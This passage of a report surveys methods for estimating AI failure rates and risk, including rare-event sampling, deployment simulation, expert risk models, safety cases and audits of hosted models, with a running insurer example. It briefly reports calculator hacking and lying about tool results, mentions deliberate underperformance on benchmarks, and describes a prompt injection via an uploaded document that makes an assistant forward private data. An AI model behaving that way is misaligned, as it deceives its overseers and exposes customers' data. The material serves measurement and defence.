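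Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rarer events, down to one in a billion, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They change the model's weights instead of its activations, so they don't need examples of the bad behaviour to start from. Their training pushes the model towards the rare event and eases off when a few answers begin to dominate the estimate. To verify these estimates, they chose events whose true probabilities they could work out independently, such as whether particular tokens appear, and used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody knows yet whether the method would work as well on a large model and a vaguer event, such as a disclosure of private information.

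In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur without altering the model. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals, and sort the unfinished answers into groups according to the model's internal activity. They copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, so that unusual beginnings get more continuations. Each answer has a weight, and if they copy one into ten, each copy gets a tenth of that weight. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they form the groups, although bad grouping makes it less precise. The samples also remain usable if the definition of a failure changes. For example, if the insurer decided that showing a stranger's policy number counts as a disclosure even without a name, it could recount its existing samples.

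Estimators can also err in different directions. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several estimators on very small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which tended to overestimate, did worse than their own method when they penalised errors in both directions about equally, but could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily. The insurer should therefore decide which kind of error would cost it more before it chooses a method.

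### Estimating rare failures from outputs alone

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only black-box access to the model being tested. It reaches rare failures in stages. RareTrap uses a separate open-weight model, called the surrogate, to turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of about 40 tokens. It creates 1,000 such prompts, sends them to the model being tested and scores the answers for severity. It keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe answers, makes small changes to their random numbers, and accepts only new prompts whose answers are at least as severe as the cut-off for that 10%. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats.

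Each stage covers one tenth of the probability of the one before. For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens in response to these short prompts. The cut-offs rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243, and about 23% of the last set reached 6,000:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

That took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such answer, which is too few to estimate a rate.

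The figure of about one in 4,300 applies only to prompts made in this way, which are strings of randomly selected tokens that no customer would type. Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in real use. Changing the surrogate changed some results by up to a factor of 100. When NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 served as its own surrogate, 54.5% of prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.9% when a small Qwen model was the surrogate.

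RareTrap is more useful for comparisons. A developer could run the same prompt generator on two versions of a model and see which is more likely to give overlong answers. Eshra and colleagues tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, both of which have a natural scale. Disclosures have no natural scale because they either happen or don't. The insurer would have to invent one, such as the number of details in an answer that match a stranger's file, and check that high scores do lead towards disclosures.

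### Replaying past conversations

A developer that has already released a model has a better source of test inputs in people's conversations with it. In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a way to use those conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains the method. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often misbehaviour will occur after release. Once the model is released, the developer grades real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

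In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including invented facts and hateful content. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, but before looking at the results. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The new model was about as likely to consider a replayed conversation a test as it was to consider a real conversation a test, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less than usual.

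Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so a factor of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the difference was not significant in the planned statistical test. The simulation was more useful where behaviour did change. It was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

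Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least that much, and the simulation also predicted the right direction for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. Those prompts can show whether a model now handles old problems, but they are a poor sample of what people ordinarily ask.

The method's best success and its worst error both involve calculator hacking, in which a model passes off sums as web searches. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit of simulated conversations and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

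To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. This ruled out error from using another model's conversations, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that responded differently. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

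The mix of conversations had a smaller effect. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Their results don't cover a sudden change in how people use a model, for example after a developer gives it new tools.

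Replaying the work of AI agents is harder, because an agent's actions can alter files or send messages. OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model given the task of telling real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

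Simulations still can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the insurer would have five disclosures a month. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Checking for unknown failures takes even more data. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004%, but it assumes the audit catches every case. Williams and colleagues instead assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gave a bound of 0.003%, about seven times higher.

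OpenAI's figures wouldn't cover the insurer even if it used an OpenAI model, because the study left out business accounts and software that calls the models directly, as the claims assistant does. But the insurer has its own record of past requests. Before switching to a new version of the hosted model, it could replay a month of them, subject to privacy law, with a simulated payment tool so that no money moves. It would also need the claim files as they stood on the day of each request, or the document search would return different results. If a million replays produced no disclosures, the insurer could expect at most about three a month, provided that next month's customers ask similar questions.

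### What outsiders can do

Auditors and academics rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real use.

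Forecasts from the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than one might expect. Williams and colleagues, whose paper covers three of the models, report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year.

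Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned, than for the other categories. WildChat is mostly brief chats, and 3% of the sample were single messages that only said hello. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

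Public data such as WildChat lets anyone run the same conversations on models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, their ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Petri's scenarios test for serious misconduct such as deception, whereas WildChat is mostly everyday chat, so the agreement may mean that both rankings reflect general quality more than rare, serious failures.

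For a specialised system, an outside auditor would do better to rely on private data than on a public dataset such as WildChat, which probably contains few questions about dental claims. The auditor could write the disclosure check, have the insurer run it on replayed requests, and receive only the totals. The auditor would then have to trust the insurer to use a fair sample, or get permission to watch it being drawn.

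### Choosing a method

The methods measure different things, so their results are not interchangeable. Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure for one input, RareTrap for a stream of artificial prompts, and Deployment Simulation for a sample of past conversations. Only Deployment Simulation directly forecasts the failure rate in real use.

| Method | Access needed | Rarity reached | Main source of error |
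|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing with the rule of three | Outputs | One in a million takes three million clean tests | Test requests that differ from real ones |
| Extreme-value forecast | Output probabilities, or many outputs per question | Up to 1,000 times more questions than in the test | Reliance on the ten highest scores, and changes in the kind of question |
| Importance sampling with altered activations | Weights | About one in 10,000 per question, from 500 samples | Harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives, and mistakes by the judge |
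| Importance sampling with altered weights | Weights | One in a billion, for simple events in small models | The same, plus unknown performance on large models |
| RareTrap | Outputs | About one in 4,000 artificial prompts | Prompts unlike anything people type |
| Deployment Simulation | Outputs and recent private conversations | About one in 200,000 messages | Differences between the simulation and the real service |
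| Replaying WildChat | Outputs and public conversations | About three in 100,000 messages | Old, short chats with little use of tools |

The disclosures that worry the insurer happen once a month, which is too rare for most of these methods to measure directly, but the steps that lead to them are more common. If the document search returns a wrong file once in 1,000 requests, replaying 100,000 requests would produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate that rate to within about 20%. The insurer can then use those cases to test the hosted model and the filters.

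## Combining the evidence into a risk estimate

The insurer's tests have bounded how often the assistant discloses the wrong records. Its directors will also want to know how much harm to expect in a year and whether it is worth paying to reduce it. To answer them, the insurer needs a risk model, an explicit calculation that links causes to harms and gives the probability and severity of those harms.

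### From a failure rate to an expected loss

The simplest risk model multiplies how often a failure occurs by the chance that a failure does harm and by the cost of that harm. The assistant handles 12 million requests a year. The insurer's fault tree put the disclosure rate at one in a million, but 3,000 clean tests rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. Suppose that 1% of disclosures do harm, for example because a stranger passes on a diagnosis, and that each harm costs the insurer €5,000. The expected annual loss at each end of the range is:

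12,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × €5,000 = €600

12,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × €5,000 = €600,000

The two lines differ only in the failure rate, so the whole range comes from not knowing that rate.

An expected loss is an average over many possible years. At the low end the insurer should expect 0.12 harms a year, which means about an 11% chance of paying €5,000 or more and an 89% chance of paying nothing.

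A director might still ask for one number, but it would mostly reflect the analyst's assumption about how likely each failure rate is. If every rate in the range is equally likely, the average loss is about €300,000. If the rate is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step (one in a million to one in 100,000, and so on), the average is about €87,000. The tests don't favour either assumption.

The 1% also needs care, because it has to be the chance of harm given a disclosure by this assistant. The insurer's records of letters posted to the wrong address are a poor source for it, because someone in a chat can ask follow-up questions about a stranger's file and could learn more than the one page they would see in a misdirected letter.

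### A six-step method for larger risks

Some risks depend on what many people do with a model, and these need a longer calculation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps for building one. They developed the method on cyberattacks, to estimate how much more damage attackers do with AI.

The analysts start by choosing scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack would give 560 of them, so they keep a smaller set that is plausible and covers the main ways AI could help. Next they break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The third step is to estimate these factors for attackers who don't use AI, mostly from past incidents. Some invented figures for ransomware, in which criminals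 lock a company's files and demand payment, show how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | €200,000 | €220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | €20 million | €52.8 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than doubles.

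The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. If an attacker gets into the company's network 40% of the time, spreads to other machines in half of those cases, and locks the files in a quarter of the cases where it has spread, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, which is the 5% in the table. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the analysts must not use the success rate of all attackers who try to lock files, because some of them would have easier targets.

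Splitting an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out a narrow step, and their combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could happen.

In the fourth step, the analysts pick measurements that can stand in for a model's usefulness to an attacker. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on a new model. In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the risk by estimating how likely a criminal group with a model would be to get through a given stage of the attack, given the hardest benchmark task that the model can solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. Then they discuss their answers and estimate again. This procedure is called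 the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

The last step combines the answers. For each probability, the analysts fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies entirely between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit, so for these they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

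(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose one of the insurer's engineers thinks that 120 disclosures a year is most likely, but that the number could be anywhere from 12 to 12,000. The weighted average is (12 + 4 × 120 + 12,000) / 6, or 2,082. The most likely number implies a loss of €6,000 a year and the average implies about €104,000. Nearly all the difference comes from the highest value, which is usually the one the expert knows least about.

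A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from the curves, multiplies them and repeats this many times, which produces a spread of possible results. Each time, it takes all its values from one expert, because mixing experts' answers can produce results that none of them believes. For example, suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 1% success rate and another expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate. Both predict one successful attack, but mixing their answers would sometimes give ten successes and sometimes 0.1.

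### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the estimated damage was higher when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they had none. The estimate for amateur phishing rose the most. No single factor drove the increase across all scenarios. The estimated risk was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the paper's two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

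In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This is at least partly an artefact, because language models supplied the estimates for these scenarios and often gave a narrower range than the one in the no-AI baseline. In the engineer's example, lowering the highest value from 12,000 disclosures to 1,200 would cut the average loss from €104,000 to €14,000, even if the best guess stayed at 120.

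Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates per round, which may explain why the others declined.

The nine experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. They agreed more about probabilities, though this may only be because a probability can't exceed 1. Ideally, an expert whose estimate is far from the group's average would also report more uncertainty. The correlation between distance from the average and reported uncertainty averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure one third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same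 answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates in the role of five security specialists, each with a fictional biography. In the ransomware scenario, where its estimates could be compared with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense when the more capable system can do everything the weaker one can.

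Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, especially now that the systems they called current are more than a year old. Their comparisons are more useful, such as those between the stages of an attack where AI helps most and least.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to judge whether AI has pushed a threat past an agreed limit. Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but each of theirs follows one kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues' networks would include many influences, including defences, and would be easy to update. In their phishing example, the volume of attacks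 may depend on which AI tools criminals can get and on how well existing filters detect the messages.

A network with two variables is enough to show the updating. Suppose that before any testing, the insurer's engineers see a 10% chance that the document search has a serious fault. With the fault, the assistant discloses a record once in 1,000 requests, and without it once in a million. An arrow runs from the fault to the disclosures. The expected loss is:

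(0.1 × €600,000) + (0.9 × €600) ≈ €60,500

If the insurer then runs 3,000 tests and sees no disclosure, it can work backwards from the results to the chance of a fault. A faulty search would pass that many tests only 5% of the time, so the chance of a fault falls to about 0.6% and the expected loss to about €3,900. A single disclosure would raise the chance of a fault to about 85% and the expected loss to about €508,000.

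The €3,900 estimate is based on the same tests as the range of €600 to €600,000. Its extra precision comes from the engineers' 10% figure and their assumption that only two failure rates are possible. A network at least shows both, so a colleague who thinks 40% is more realistic can change the figure and see how the estimate changes.

Larger networks are much harder to fill in. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

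### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give up precision to cover more kinds of risk. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, each spanning about an order of magnitude.

Assessors find the questions by working through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the access it has and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They also ask whether the system could fail at something people want or succeed at something they don't want.

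One of their examples could easily happen to the insurer. An attacker uploads a document that contains hidden instructions, the system stores it with its other documents, and when it later retrieves the document it forwards private data to a stranger. The insurer's fault tree has no such route. For misuse, the framework multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

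The assistant can certainly read uploaded documents, so the first probability is 1. The insurer might put the chance that somebody tries this in a given year at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt does harm at 10% to 100%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1% to 10% a year. Each of the two estimated ranges spans a factor of ten, but their product spans a factor of a hundred, so multiplying many such estimates can give a range too wide to be useful.

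Numerical bands are still better than labels such as "medium", because two people can agree that a risk is medium when one means once a year and the other means once a century.

### Objections to the numbers

A probability calculation needs a list of possible events, and for AI nobody can write a complete one. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues regard this as the central limitation of current risk analysis. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage is and how to look for it. With advanced AI, nobody may have even imagined some of the harms. Analysts who infer future risks only from past events leave even more off the list.

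Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. For AI, one team would write equally detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly, so that over time they consider events nobody had imagined before. In their mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, provided the costs of writing and assessing scenarios are reasonable. It should also reduce some fears, because an implausible disaster may look less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen.

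A health insurer is well placed to try this, since it already employs underwriters. But the exercise can't show how many possible disasters nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that many current risk models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help the insurer choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

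Another objection is that risk models treat their factors as more independent than they are. Murray and colleagues concede that their method ignores the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it, although easier attacks probably attract more attackers. The steps within an attack are related too. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is good at hacking. If it is, each of three steps succeeds half the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds one time in ten. Each step then has an average success rate of 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 2.7%. The correct figure is:

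(0.5 × 0.5³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.063

The attack is more than twice as likely to succeed as the simple product suggests. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error by making each estimate depend on a benchmark score, but that doesn't help if the score is wrong. If the model deliberately underperformed, for instance, every estimate based on the score will be too low. Modelling all the links between factors isn't practical either, because five factors have ten possible pairs, ten factors have 45, and there is rarely enough data to estimate how strongly each pair is related.

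The experts also have little data, because companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Few people understand both AI and a field such as ransomware, but replacing them with language models creates another problem. According to the workshop paper, the kind of system being assessed then helps to assess the risk. There is some evidence that experts can at least recognise a bad estimate. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security specialist for review, and he objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and the falsified figures may have been easier to spot than an honest mistake.

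The range of €600 to €600,000 also leaves out rare disasters, because it is based on disclosures happening one at a time. With the same 1% chance of harm and €5,000 cost, the earlier example of a breach of 10,000 records once in a thousand months would add an average of €6,000 a year, ten times the low estimate for ordinary disclosures. The breach would cost nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and €500,000 in the other. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately, since experts who estimate an average tend to leave them out.

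The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check the results. Engineers can compare a flood model with a century of floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by giving AI to one group of novice hackers but not to another and comparing the difference with the experts' prediction. Murray and colleagues hope to publish such predictions before the trials. They also point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage can turn out to be wrong, unlike a forecast of "significantly" more damage.

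Even a model with poor numbers can improve a decision, because building it requires people to state their assumptions and helps them see which one matters most. Suppose the insurer is also unsure about the chance of harm, which could be 0.5% to 2%, and the cost, which could be €2,500 to €10,000. The expected loss now ranges from €150 to €2.4 million. The chance of harm and the cost each vary fourfold, while the failure rate varies a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, where the ranges add up, the failure rate accounts for 71% of the total. The insurer should therefore spend any further money on testing the assistant rather than on studying compensation payments.

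Disagreement also becomes more useful, because two directors who argue about whether the assistant is "too risky" may find that they disagree only about the chance of harm. The workshop paper suggests building several models with different assumptions for the same reason. If the models give different totals but rank the safeguards in the same order, the insurer can choose a safeguard without settling which total is right.

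I would not want to lean on any of these replies to justify releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Safety cases and thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a claim, such as "the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about insurance claims", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One might be that the insurer has found every important route to a disclosure, and another that the filters block nearly all of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

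Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases. The people making one may define the system's use so narrowly that the argument leaves out inconvenient risks, and a single false claim can invalidate the whole case. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and an insurer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure of all ten. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of every claim.

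A safety case builds on a risk model. The model produces estimates, and the safety case is the argument that those estimates, together with the other evidence, justify using the system. Readers of the insurer's safety case should look hardest at the claim that the insurer has found every important route to harm, because the tests support that claim least.

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for the harm that would follow. Jackson and colleagues found that these thresholds often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Some companies give numbers. The AI company Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of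 certain attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that figure.

Thresholds are more credible if an organisation chooses them before it sees the risk estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before the risks are identified and analysed. An insurer that calculates a loss of €300,000 and only then discusses what it can tolerate will be tempted to settle on a threshold of €350,000.

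### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to model how each of the most serious risks from their most advanced models could lead to harm, and to estimate each risk. These risks include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Measure 3.3, the code's section on risk modelling, sets an undefined "state of the art" standard for methods.

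California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, concerns catastrophic risks. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, these are risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers of the most advanced models must define and assess thresholds for such risks, and publish their assessments and the measures they take. The other paper by Jackson and colleagues describes the law more strongly, as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger those measures. A developer should rely on the statute rather than on either summary.

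The code and the law both leave the method largely open, so one developer might publish a Monte Carlo estimate and another a set of broad bands, and a reader would have no sound way to compare them. The insurer also wouldn't get its answer from these requirements, because they apply to the developer of the hosted model and concern disasters far larger than the disclosure of a claim file.

### Reporting the claims assistant's risk

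The insurer should report its estimate in a form that lets a director see where it came from and what could make it wrong:

| Part of the report | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| Result | Expected loss of €600 to €600,000 a year from disclosures of other customers' records |
| Source of the range | The low end comes from the fault tree, and the high end from 3,000 clean tests |
| Assumptions | 12 million requests a year, harm from 1% of disclosures, €5,000 per harm, filters that fail independently (low end only), tests that resemble real requests (high end only) |
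| Not tested | Payment confirmations, documents with hidden instructions, a backdoor in the classifier, a large breach |
| Not counted | Distress to customers beyond what the insurer pays for, fines, lost business |
| System tested | Dates, model versions and settings, with hashes of the classifier and adapter |

The €600,000 is the high end of the estimate for failures that the tests could have detected. It may not cover the untested items, and a large breach could cost more.

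The report should also state what evidence would change the decision. Suppose a better check on outgoing messages would cost €50,000 a year and stop nearly all disclosures. With the other assumptions fixed, it would pay for itself if the assistant disclosed a record more than once in 12,000 requests, so the insurer only needs to know whether the rate is above or below that threshold. If 36,000 independent, realistic tests produced no disclosures, the upper bound on the rate would fall to one in 12,000, and the check would be hard to justify on cost alone. If the same tests produced ten disclosures, the expected loss would be about €167,000 a year and the insurer should buy the check.

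## Repeating the measurement after release

The insurer's risk estimate describes the claims assistant as it was when it was tested. It can go out of date even if the insurer changes nothing, because suppliers update the parts they host and customers start asking different questions. Suppose the insurer takes over a smaller company with many old family policies, and questions about these policies rise from 1% of requests to 3%. If every disclosure comes from such a question, the number of disclosures will about triple, even though each part of the assistant works as before.

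An estimate also goes out of date when the agent gets new tools. An agent with five tools has 780 possible sequences of up to four calls. Adding a sixth tool raises that to 1,554, so about half of the sequences weren't possible when the insurer tested the agent.

### When a hosted model changes

The best-known study of a changing hosted model is dated but still a useful warning about how to interpret such changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

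The June version of GPT-4 labelled almost every number composite (not prime), which is enough to score about 50%. It had also stopped showing its work despite an instruction in the prompt to think step by step, and its average answer was four characters long, down from 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall in accuracy came from the June version no longer following an instruction that had helped the March version.

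Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model can stop displaying an ability it still has. They were responding to the study's first version, which tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version was checking for divisors.

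Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, which produced the 84% and 51% figures, and the March version classified most of the primes and most of the composites correctly. The two results are compatible because the two teams used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that identified only those composites and answered "prime" for everything else would score about 91%, so the March score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

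For the insurer, the distinction matters mainly for repairs, since new instructions may restore a behaviour but not a lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that either kind of change can break a product. The June version of GPT-4 also tended to add extra text around its code, so the code no longer ran as delivered. Similarly, the insurer's hosted model might start writing policy numbers with spaces. A filter that looks for ten unbroken digits would miss them, and disclosures would rise even though the model was no less capable.

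Some developers offer dated snapshots of their models, and the insurer should use one if it can. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months. The insurer would also have to trust that a snapshot's label still refers to the same model with the same settings.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

A buyer can check that label with a statistical test that needs only outputs. In the version from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the buyer sends the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test. Two answers count as similar if they often have the same token in the same position. The test then calculates:

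gap = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, so the gap is close to zero. If the three averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, the gap is 0.12. To check whether chance could explain a gap that large, the buyer shuffles all the answers into two random sets, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times.

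With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the parameters that Meta had published, whereas chance would account for only one or two at that false-alarm rate. Some services were further from the original than a different model would have been. Lower precision or a wrongly implemented setting can have the same effect, so this doesn't prove that anyone was cheating.

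The insurer has no trusted copy of its hosted model, but it can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference. It should save a few hundred answers on the day it runs its risk tests. If later answers didn't match these, that would show that something had changed, but not whether the risk had gone up or down. A match would be only mildly reassuring, because 250 answers are too few to detect a failure rate rising from one in a million to one in 100,000.

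A dishonest company might recognise a test that keeps repeating the same prompts, and send those prompts to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by asking the service ordinary questions, once each. For each question, the auditor generates many answers with a trusted copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the models match, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 answers out of 100 should fall in the least predictable tenth. If 40 do, the models probably differ. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the insurer could use the test on an open-weight model it rents from a cloud company, but not on its closed one.

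### Detecting a partial substitution

A company could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes an audit called IRIS that checks for this by asking for random numbers and strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, so an answer that would be unusual from the advertised model suggests that a different model produced it.

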